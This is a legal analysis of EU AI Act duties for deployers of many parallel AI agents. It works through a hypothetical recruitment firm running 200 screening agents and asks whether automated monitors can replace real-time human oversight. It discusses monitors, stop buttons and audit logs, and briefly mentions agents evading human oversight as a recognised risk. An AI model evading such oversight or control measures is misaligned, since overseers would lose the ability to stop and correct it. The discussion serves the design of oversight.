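# Monitoring duties for deployers of fast, parallel AI agents, and whether automated monitoring can replace real-time human supervision

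## AI agents, deployers and the meaning of real-time supervision

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates the development, sale and use of AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest requirements concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Organisations that use such systems will have to monitor them in operation and assign people to oversee them, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

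AI agents make both duties harder to interpret. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that much AI regulation assumes a human user stands between an AI system and its effects on the world, and that agents break this assumption. An agent can send an email or change a database itself, and one company can run hundreds of agents at once, acting faster than anyone can read what they do. This has led to disputes over what the duties require of such a company and whether software may do the monitoring instead of a person.

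### What an agent does, step by step

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, with little human direction between steps. It is usually built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. The software around the model connects it to tools such as a database, a mailbox, a web browser or a command line.

Suppose a recruiter gives an agent the goal of finding the ten best applicants for a post. The model first writes a plan that breaks the goal into an ordered list of smaller tasks. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, in this case a request to open one applicant's CV. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result, the text of the CV, to what the model reads next. The model uses that result to produce the next step, which might be opening another CV, searching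 for a missing certificate or giving a score. The loop runs until the model's output marks the goal as reached or something stops it. The ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results is called the trace, and it is the necessary starting point for finding out what an agent did.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the Act and related laws apply to agents, describes much the same sequence and treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. Two other features on its list probably matter more for supervision. Agents carry out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, and those steps change things outside the agent. An agent may therefore have sent a mistaken email before anyone notices the error, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no such effect until somebody acts on it.

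An AI agent's error can be spread over many actions. In a small trial in 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent found suppliers for the drinks employees wanted and managed the inventory, but had lost money by the end of the month. It had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. Because these mistakes accumulated over the whole trial, a supervisor who checked one sale, or ten, could easily have found nothing wrong.

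### How one organisation comes to run many agents

A model is software, so an organisation can add a second agent by starting another copy. Each copy has its own task and trace, and no copy has to wait for another to finish. Agents can also start other agents. A lead agent may split its goal into parts, pass each part to a sub-agent through an ordinary tool call, and collect the results, so the person who set the goal may never have decided how many agents would run. From here on, "parallel agents" means several agents, or several copies of one agent, working at the same time for one organisation.

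The Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues regard the gap as deliberate, since lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems whatever their internal design. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the official view so far in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, published on its help desk for the Act. It says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks), will usually have some form of interface, and will therefore count as an AI system. The rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models then apply as usual, including the high-risk rules if the agent is classed as high-risk. Some obligations already apply to agents that are not high-risk, including the transparency rules for systems that interact with people, in force since August 2026. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

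### Provider and deployer

The Act divides its duties by role. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the legal wording in *Article 3*. Often another company supplies the underlying model. For example, a recruitment firm might use a screening agent from a software vendor who built it on a large AI laboratory's model. The vendor is then the provider and the recruitment firm is the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model's developer has most of the technical expertise, while the deployer knows how people actually use the system. The provider has to close much of this gap through the instructions for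 use, which tell the deployer how to operate, oversee and monitor the system.

A firm can be a deployer without having technical control of the system, according to guidelines the Commission published in November 2026 on the Act's transparency rules. The guidelines tie the role to responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary, highlights this passage but also notes that a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, an employer who hires a recruitment firm and leaves the methods to it would probably not be the deployer of the firm's agents, and the recruitment firm would be. The guidelines were written for transparency duties, so applying them to high-risk duties is an inference, though the legal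 definition of a deployer is the same.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation may also become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs, or by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. It would then have to assess the system's conformity with the Act, compile technical documentation and register the system in an EU database, in addition to any obligations it has as a user. With agents, an organisation can easily become a provider by accident, because a few paragraphs of instructions may be enough to turn a general office assistant into a screening tool.

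### The use decides the class

A high-risk AI system is one that the Act subjects to its strictest requirements because of its use, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both grounds, though even the final version will not bind the courts. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The Commission describes this list of uses as exhaustive, and software development is not one of the eight areas.

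Screening job applicants is on the list. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of the same help desk, gives as one example a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The draft guidelines state more generally that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and so does not by itself change its class. Because the need for human oversight follows from the system's purpose, a firm cannot leave the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer.

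Some hiring tasks are exempt because they are narrow and procedural. The European Commission gives interview scheduling and emails that acknowledge an application as examples. Under its draft guidelines, an organisation could not make a screening agent exempt by splitting it into one agent that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that writes to applicants. The Commission would assess linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, and only parts that are genuinely separable from the decision would keep their exemption.

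A coding agent can run the same loop of plan, call and result as an agent that processes CVs, but it is usually not high-risk. In Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy, a coding agent takes a task description, writes code, runs tests, fixes faults and commits the result to a repository. They list transparency duties and possibly product-security law for it, but no high-risk classification. An agent that repairs IT systems may still be high-risk if those systems run critical infrastructure. The draft guidelines would also treat an agent as high-risk from the start if its provider markets it as suitable for anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as needed clarity, because it had been unsettled whether a provider could avoid the classification just by describing its product narrowly.

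Most measurements of agents at work come from software engineering, where the high-risk duties will usually not apply. How well these findings carry over to hiring is uncertain. A programmer can often test a code change before release and reverse it afterwards, whereas an applicant who was wrongly rejected may have taken another job by the time anyone notices. But screening steps resemble one another far more than programming steps do, which could make odd behaviour easier to spot.

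### An illustration: 200 screening agents

In this hypothetical case, with invented figures, a recruitment firm buys an agent that a vendor sells for screening job applicants, and runs 200 copies in parallel. Each copy takes one consequential action every 30 seconds, by ranking an applicant, rejecting one, or sending one a message that affects the application. A consequential action is one that affects a person or is hard or impossible to undo.

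One copy takes two such actions a minute, or 960 in an eight-hour day. All 200 copies take 192,000, or between six and seven every second. The traces contain even more steps, because each consequential action follows several smaller ones, such as opening a file or looking up a qualification. The firm is a deployer and the agent is a high-risk system, as it would be if the firm ran only one copy. Once the duties apply, the firm has to work out what overseeing 192,000 actions a day involves.

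### Three acts and three timings

People use "oversight" for at least three different acts. The first is monitoring, which means observing the system in operation to notice malfunctions, risks and incidents. At the recruitment firm, this would include noticing that since Tuesday the agents have rejected nearly everyone with a gap in their employment history. The second is intervening to change what happens, as when someone blocks a message, overrides a ranking, pauses one copy or stops all 200. The third is answering for the outcome, which means having to explain a rejection to the applicant or to an authority and bearing the consequences if it was unlawful.

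Monitoring, intervening and answering for decisions are easily separated. An analyst with a dashboard but no stop button can monitor but cannot intervene. A director may answer for decisions she never saw. Software can monitor, and it can intervene in a technical sense, for instance through a rule that holds back every rejection containing a certain phrase, but it cannot answer for anything in law. The Act defines a deployer as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, and software is none of these.

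When Anthropic repeated its vending-machine trial, it added a second AI agent, the "CEO", to oversee the first, a simple case of software overseeing software. Results in the company's own offices improved substantially. But Anthropic had also improved the models, so the second agent may explain only part of the gain, and the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters and gave away a games console, as Gardhouse and colleagues report.

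Oversight also varies in its timing. When approval is required before an action, the agent waits until a person agrees. Nannini and colleagues place this at one end of a range from confirming every action to confirming none. If the recruitment firm required such approval for every action, its agents could work no faster than the people approving them.

Watching during an action reverses the default, so the action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. The time available depends on the gap between the agent's tool call and its effect. For an email, that gap may be under a second unless the firm builds in a delay. Supervising rejection emails that are held for an hour is a very different job for staff from supervising ones that are sent at once.

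In review afterwards, a person reads the trace, or a sample of traces, after the action has taken effect and repairs what can still be repaired. The firm can correct a ranking if nobody has yet relied on it. It can write again to a rejected applicant, but it cannot undo the weeks of delay.

Real-time human supervision here means that a person follows the system's actions as they happen and can intervene before they take effect. Someone who reads an alert a minute after an email has gone out is only reviewing the action. The Act's original list of 68 definitions does not include human oversight or real-time supervision. It does define "real-time" for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the term covers identification without significant delay and also "limited short delays". That definition does not extend to the supervision of other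 systems.

The dispute over parallel agents is about which of the three acts a person must perform, and when. The recruitment firm could have a person approve each of the day's rejections before it goes out. It could instead have software check all 192,000 actions and hold back a few hundred for a person to decide on, or let everything through and have someone read a sample of traces the next morning. The firm is responsible for the outcome in all three arrangements.

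## What the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, and it mainly determines whether the recruitment firm must monitor its 200 agents and how closely. These duties do not apply yet, and when they do, they usually won't cover a company that runs 200 coding agents. This section uses the wording from *Article 26*, a page of the European Commission's help desk for the Act. That wording is still current because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, did not change Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26.

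Article 26 sets out two separate duties that people often confuse. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people, and paragraph 5 requires them to monitor the system and act on what they find. The next section examines whether human oversight means watching in real time.

### The monitoring sentence

The first sentence of Article 26(5) requires deployers to "monitor the operation" of the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. It sets no frequency, minimum sample or deadline. It does not contain the words "real time" or require a person to do the monitoring.

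Both omissions look meaningful, because the drafters used "real-time" in the rules on biometric identification and required in Article 26(2) that human oversight be assigned to "natural persons". The monitoring sentence names only deployers, which are mostly companies, and a company can monitor through staff, software or both. The sentence therefore does not prevent the recruitment firm from using an automated monitor (software that checks an agent's actions and flags, blocks or pauses them) to review all 192,000 consequential actions a day. The omissions are limited evidence, though, because Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "duly monitor" their operation, which means the human oversight duty still involves some human monitoring.

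The reference to Article 72 connects the firm to the vendor's own monitoring, because that article obliges every provider of a high-risk system to run a post-market monitoring system. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the whole Act, the definition of this monitoring covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, so that it can spot any need for immediate correction. Much of that experience has to come from deployers. If three recruitment firms each notice that the agent misreads foreign degree certificates, each may assume the problem is local, but a vendor who hears from all three can recognise a fault in the product.

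The Act does not explain when informing the provider is "relevant". The Commission must adopt guidance on providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment, and this may help. The guidance will include a template, but lawmakers dropped the Commission's power to make a template binding, so providers may still differ widely in the data they ask deployers for.

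### Suspicion, suspension and serious incidents

Article 26(5) also requires deployers to act on risks they find through monitoring. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), it must, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules). It must also suspend use of the system. Article 79(1) takes its definition of risk from product-safety law. A system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

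This threshold is low, since nobody needs to have been harmed and the deployer does not need proof. Suppose the recruitment firm notices Tuesday's jump in rejections of applicants with employment gaps. Many people with such gaps have been ill or have cared for children, so the pattern could easily amount to unlawful discrimination. The firm would probably have to notify and suspend at that point, before it knew the cause.

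The firm would also probably have to stop all 200 copies. It must suspend the use of "that system", and the paragraph does not provide for pausing only one copy or one type of action. Since the copies share a design, they are likely to share its faults. The firm might argue that the system itself was sound and that a single copy had received a corrupted settings file. That could be right in a given case, but the firm would need to produce good evidence quickly.

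The suspension clause covers risks from use "in accordance with the instructions", so it does not literally apply if the risk arises because the firm ignored them. The firm would then be in breach of Article 26(1), which requires it to follow the instructions.

Automated monitoring makes it harder to say when a deployer has "reason to consider" something. If the firm's monitor records the jump in rejections on Wednesday and nobody opens the alert until Friday, the Act does not settle whether the firm had reason on Wednesday. A firm that installed the monitor to catch such jumps would have a weak case for arguing that it had no reason until someone read the alert. The duty to notify promptly also indirectly limits how slow monitoring can be. A firm that reads its traces once a month might go weeks without having reason to consider anything, but an authority could fairly doubt that it was monitoring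 at all.

Deployers have a stricter duty when they identify a serious incident. They must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last of these is the ground that matters for recruitment. Harm to health or property must be serious to count, but the Act does not say the same of rights infringements, so read literally, a single discriminatory rejection could qualify.

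Informing the provider first makes sense if the product is at fault, because the provider can warn its other customers. If the firm cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the firm with the necessary changes, and it must make the report to the authorities that the provider would normally make. The report is normally due within 15 days of the firm becoming aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and the most widespread harms. Reporting under Article 73 also depends on a causal link between the system and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link can be difficult to establish for agents, because the harm may come from the model, a tool, the deployer's settings or some combination. A recruitment firm without access to the model would struggle to separate these causes alone.

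### What the instructions for use must contain

Because deployers monitor "on the basis of" the instructions for use, much of the duty's content comes from the provider. Article 13 obliges the provider to write instructions that are complete, correct and clear to deployers. They must cover, among other things:

- the intended purpose of the system, and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has measured for it;
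- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use it;
- what input data it needs, and how to interpret its output;
- the human oversight measures, including technical ones that help the deployer interpret the output;
- the maintenance it needs and how often;
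- where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret its logs.

This list does not include a monitoring schedule. The oversight measures and the logs come closest, and the provider has a lot of freedom in how to write them.

The accuracy figures may be less useful for monitoring than they look. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy requires a clear standard of what is correct, which many agent tasks lack. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Ranking job applicants has the same problem, since experienced recruiters may disagree about the order. A vendor could measure accuracy as agreement with past hiring decisions, but then an agent that copied old prejudices would score well. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it had learned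 from past hiring data to mark down CVs mentioning women's activities. For a recruitment firm, the performance figures for specific groups are probably the better baseline.

Even a conscientious vendor may have little to put in the instructions. It often builds on another company's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure rules for model developers too limited to support hands-on oversight of agents. The model developer also cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects the model to particular tools and data. Some of what the recruitment firm needs to know about its agents may therefore not be written down anywhere when it starts using them.

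### Two sets of instructions for the same agent

Suppose, again using invented figures, that 40% of the recruitment firm's consequential actions are rejections, or 76,800 a day, and that a person needs two minutes to review each one.

In one version of the example, the vendor tells its customers to review a random 2% of rejections every day, to compare rejection rates by sex and age group every week, and to report any shift above a stated margin. The firm then has 1,536 rejections to review each day, about 51 hours of work in total, enough to occupy six or seven people. Software can do the weekly comparison. Nobody has to watch an agent live, and the firm can do all its reviewing after the rejections have gone out.

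In the other version, the vendor tells its customers to hold every rejection until a trained reviewer has confirmed it. The same firm with the same agents now needs 2,560 hours of review a day, or 320 reviewers, which is more than the number of agents it has. It would have to slow the agents down drastically or find another vendor.

The second possibility shows the weakness of the scheme, because vendors know that customers will tend to prefer instructions that require less of them. The main legal check is Article 14, which requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A vendor that wrote light instructions just to please customers could breach its own duties. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, most providers assess their own compliance before selling, and the Act requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. The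 technical standards meant to make these requirements more precise are also late. Until authorities start checking, competing vendors could plausibly describe very different monitoring regimes for similar screening agents.

A vendor might also tell customers only to "monitor the system appropriately". The firm would then have to decide what to check. It would still have the duties to notify and suspend, but an authority would find it harder to prove that a particular form of monitoring was missing.

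### The "passive observation" reading

Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 26(5) narrowly, as mandating "only passive observation and suspension" when risks arise. They argue that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them, because the general duty to follow the provider's instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They add in a note that a duty to audit in real time "may be found" in Article 26(5), depending on what the instructions contain.

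This seems right for the monitoring sentence alone, but it is less convincing for Article 26 as a whole. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with the instructions. Article 13 puts the human oversight measures in those instructions, so a firm that skips one of the measures is not following the instructions. Article 26(3) also supports this reading, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It would be odd to protect a deployer's freedom in how it carries out measures that it was free to ignore.

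In its non-binding summary of the article, the European Commission also tells deployers to use systems "according to instructions, with competent human oversight".

One objection is that Article 26(3) only preserves a freedom and creates no duty, so an authority would have to rely on Article 26(1) to fine a firm for skipping an oversight measure. That paragraph requires "appropriate" measures, and a firm could argue that employing 320 reviewers is not appropriate. A court might also hesitate to punish a company for breaching a duty that lawmakers could easily have spelled out but did not. No court can have ruled on this, because the duties do not yet apply.

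On balance, the better reading is that the recruitment firm must carry out the oversight measures its vendor specifies but may choose how. The dispute matters only when the vendor has specified something demanding. Under the sampling instructions, both readings require nearly the same thing of the firm. Under the instructions to hold every rejection, a firm that only observed and stood ready to suspend would be taking a serious legal risk. Gardhouse and colleagues are still right about the underlying design problem. The instructions can impose a real-time duty, but the vendor writes them, even though the deployer is closest to what the agents do.

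The European Commission may settle some of this. The amending regulation requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, refers to guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers as still to come. These will not bind the courts, but member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties, so a deployer would be unwise to ignore them.

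### Logs, and the data needed to find bias

The firm needs a record of rejections to notice that they have risen since Tuesday. Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law, for example, may require earlier deletion of some applicants' details.

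In six months of working days, the recruitment firm's agents would take about 25 million consequential actions. No one will read all of a log that long, so its value depends on whether the firm can search it and compute trends from it.

The log may also hold less than a full trace. Article 12 ties logging to certain purposes and does not expressly require a record of every model call and tool result. Entries with only a time, an applicant number and the word "rejected" would show a jump in rejections but not its cause, which might be a search three steps earlier that returned the wrong person's record. Deployers also have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agents run on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the logs, and Article 19 gives it a similar duty to keep them. The recruitment firm could then comply with Article 26(6) while holding almost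 no logs itself, and would depend on the vendor for any investigation.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the logging requirement does not explicitly focus on fair treatment. A log might record every rejection but not the applicants' ethnicity or disability, and then no monitor, human or automated, could compare rejection rates between these groups. Data protection law makes it hard to collect such information. The amending regulation eases this by adding Article 4a, which lets deployers of high-risk systems exceptionally process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Before July 2026, the Act allowed only providers to do this.

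Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate. The deployer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not pass the data to other parties or give them access, which could be a problem for a firm that wants to outsource its automated monitoring. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias, so whether anyone does may again depend on the vendor's instructions.

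### Banks and other financial institutions

Article 26(5) deems a financial institution to have fulfilled the monitoring obligation if it complies with the internal governance rules that EU financial services law already imposes on it. The institution also keeps the logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. A bank that uses agents to score borrowers therefore does not need a second monitoring regime for the AI Act.

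The clause applies to a type of organisation and is not limited to financial uses. Read literally, it would also cover a bank that runs screening agents on its own job applicants, even though governance rules for banks were probably not written with rejected applicants in mind. But the clause mentions only the monitoring obligation, so a bank probably still has to assign human oversight, suspend a risky system and report serious incidents like any other deployer. The financial rules that apply in place of Article 26(5) vary with the activity, and those for algorithmic trading already require real-time monitoring.

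### Fines and enforcement

Article 99 allows fines for breaches of Article 26 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is the lower of the two, and the July 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to qualify as SMEs. A recruitment group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. For practices that the Act bans outright, Legal 500 gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

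National market surveillance authorities will supervise most deployers. The Commission's AI Office is exclusively responsible for many systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or a company in the same group, also developed. It supervises a deployer of such a system only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. An AI laboratory that used its own agent to screen its job applicants would therefore answer to the AI Office, whereas the recruitment firm would answer to its national authority.

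### When the duties begin

Under the European Union's amending regulation, Article 26, like the other high-risk duties, applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay allows time to finish the late technical standards and for slower member states to set up their authorities. Legal 500 stresses that lawmakers fixed the dates rather than making them conditional on the standards, so companies should not count on another extension.

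Some deployers will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to its operators, including deployers, only once its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the regulation, a system's market date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. The recruitment firm could therefore buy a screening agent in 2029 and have no duty to monitor it under Article 26 if the vendor had sold the same design since, for example, November 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

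This exemption may not last long for AI agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect new tools. The regulation does not settle whether a new model inside an otherwise unchanged agent is a significant design change. That would be hard to deny if the new model noticeably changed which applicants the agent rejected.

Regulated products that share the later date are also not all treated the same way. Medical devices, toys and lifts stay within the main scheme, but the Commission may limit certain requirements where product law already protects people equally well. It may limit Article 13, which covers instructions for use, but not Article 26, which contains the monitoring duty. A hospital could therefore keep its duty to monitor while product law set the rules for the instructions it monitors by.

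Machinery is now on a separate list of products to which most of the Act, including Article 26, does not apply directly. The Commission must add the Act's technical requirements and several provider duties to machinery law, but it does not have to add Article 26. A factory running an AI-controlled machine may therefore have none of the deployer duties described here.

### Colorado and South Korea

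Colorado and South Korea have designed deployer duties differently from the EU. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, relied on periodic checks. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, review each system at least once a year for algorithmic discrimination, and notify the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering any. The legislature later postponed and reopened the law, so the 2024 text may not match what Colorado now requires. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats hiring as a high-impact use. It requires risk management, human supervision and record-keeping, but mainly from businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An employer that only uses a hiring tool it has bought may fall outside those duties, whereas the EU Act would treat it as a deployer.

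## Whether the duty of human oversight means watching in real time

Unlike monitoring, human oversight has to rest with people. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's online text, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14, as it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission help desk, *Article 14*), requires the provider to build the system so that such people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Neither provision mentions real time. They do not apply before December 2027, and they will not apply to most coding agents at all.

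Article 26(2) does not specify a number of overseers, a ratio of people to agents or hours of duty, so the recruitment firm could in theory make one person responsible for all 200 copies of its screening agent. That would be risky, because the article requires overseers to have the "necessary" authority and support. Someone who needs a manager's signature to pause the agents does not have the necessary authority, and someone who faces 192,000 consequential actions a day without tools or colleagues can hardly have the necessary support.

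Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". That period normally lasts months or years, and someone who reads traces every morning is overseeing the agents during it. The paragraph also describes what the design must make possible, which is different from requiring a person to be watching at any given moment. But a firm whose staff set the agents up and never looked at them again would clearly fall short.

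### What the overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
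- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The verbs in the fourth item imply different timings. An overseer can disregard or override a ranking before a recruiter uses it, but she can reverse only something that has already happened, so the lawmakers evidently expected some oversight to take place afterwards.

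Stopping the agents in a safe state takes more than switching the software off. Suppose the overseer presses the stop button when one copy has marked an applicant as rejected in the database but has not yet written to him, while another copy has sent a different applicant a rejection without recording it. Freezing everything would leave the first applicant waiting for an answer and the second applicant's record wrong. A better stop would immediately block new messages, complete or undo half-finished steps, halt any sub-agents, and list what each copy was doing. The vendor has to build this, and the Act does not define "safe state". The firm also needs someone within reach of the button whenever the agents run, but that person need not watch a screen if an alarm can alert them.

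### Proportionality, and the one case of compulsory checking

Article 14(3) requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Proportionality can require more oversight as well as less. Since autonomy is one of the criteria, a vendor would struggle to argue that its agents need fewer safeguards because they act without asking.

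Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires people to verify each result. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

This rule requires approval before an action, not supervision in real time. The system may find a match in a second, and the two people may take an hour to check it. If the same rule applied to the recruitment firm's 76,800 daily rejections, and two people each spent two minutes on every rejection, the firm would need 640 reviewers.

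Article 14(5) suggests that Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output, because lawmakers wrote that requirement down when they wanted it. The ordinary measures vary with risk, and none of them requires a person to review every result. Article 14(5) applies "in addition" to those measures, but it seems strained to read it as only adding a second reviewer to a first one whom the Act already expects.

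### A live view and a working stop

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. They read Article 14(4) as assuming that an overseer can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They consider both assumptions naive for agents, which act at superhuman speed and scale, interact with sub-agents, and make decisions in ways that people only partly understand.

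They also doubt the usual emergency tools. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. A rollback needs a defined safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. The objection to kill switches applies less to the stop button in Article 14(4), since a person can press it for a reason nobody listed beforehand, though they still have to notice that reason. The objection to rollbacks is harder to answer, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers vendors little help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code identifies the evasion of human oversight as a source of risk but does not discuss emergency stops at the model level.

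If the Act presupposes a live, intelligible view of everything agents do, vendors of fast agents mostly cannot comply without slowing them down. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that effective oversight could remove much of the reason for using agents in the first place. But the text supports only part of their reading. It explicitly mentions stopping and reversing, but it doesn't require understanding in real time, because the overseer's task is to detect anomalies and she can find many of those in the previous day's traces. The jump in rejections of applicants with employment gaps, for example, would be hard to see without reviewing past traces.

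When an agent ranks an applicant 40th out of 300, watching it live adds little if somebody checks the ranking before a recruiter relies on it. But once the agent has sent a rejection, an override comes too late, and pressing the stop button protects only later applicants. On this reading, the vendor would have to delay rejections long enough for a person to understand and block them.

### A decision and a record for every action

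*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post apparently by Henri Sirkkavaara on Futurium, the Commission's discussion forum, argues that oversight of an agent is only meaningful at the level of individual actions. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each of those calls would pass any reasonable test before deployment, but in sequence they are a textbook case of data theft.

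Sirkkavaara reads Article 14 together with the Act's rules on risk management, logging and instructions, and concludes that deployers need a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The software would permit each consequential action, deny it or refer it to a person, and record why. It would attach a range to each risk score, because a score of 0.4 that could be anything from 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one known to lie between 0.35 and 0.45. Each log entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, which would expose later tampering. The software would also recalibrate its risk scores as results came in.

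This sets strict requirements for evidence but fairly loose ones for human involvement. In a reply under the post, Sirkkavaara says that software should score every action and send only the riskiest ones to human reviewers. If the recruitment firm sent reviewers 1% of its consequential actions, they would receive 1,920 a day, which would take about 64 hours to review at two minutes each.

Article 14 offers some support, since an overseer who can override the output "in any particular situation" must be able to reach individual outputs. But it does not require a recorded decision for each output, and Sirkkavaara accepts that the Act prescribes no technical architecture for oversight. The post also treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers, although Article 14 is about how providers design systems. Sirkkavaara presents Vaara, an open-source tool that produces this kind of evidence, and so may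 have an interest in the conclusion.

The data-theft example is also a reason not to judge actions one at a time. Software that assessed each call in isolation would let all three through, because the danger lies in the sequence. Similarly, each rejection of a person with an employment gap might look defensible on its own.

Remy Wehrung, who replied to the post in April 2026, asked why anyone had given an agent those three permissions together. Wehrung argued that oversight should include justifying what the deployer delegates, and that checking every action could turn into permanent suspicion. Regulators, he noted, do not review every keystroke of every bank employee. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and show staff only a small fraction. They largely agreed that deployers need both justified permissions and records of what the agent did. The remaining question is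 whether a missing record for one action would itself breach Article 14, and the article's wording does not support that reading.

A record of the score and the reason for allowing each action would help whoever later corrected the ranking. It would also help the firm explain the rejection to the applicant, but it would not recall the message. The last chance to stop the message came before the tool call, when software was probably making the decision.

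### Timing that depends on the action

Article 14(3) also supports a more flexible reading, under which later review, live intervention and continuous statistical checks each have a place, depending on the consequences of the action. An agent can go ahead with an action that the firm can undo, leaving a person to review it later, but a person must be able to intervene before an irreversible action takes effect.

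Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's foundational task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Their entry for recruitment agents includes ranking candidates, scheduling interviews, drafting rejection emails and conducting initial screening by chat. A vendor could use such a list to set a form of oversight for each item.

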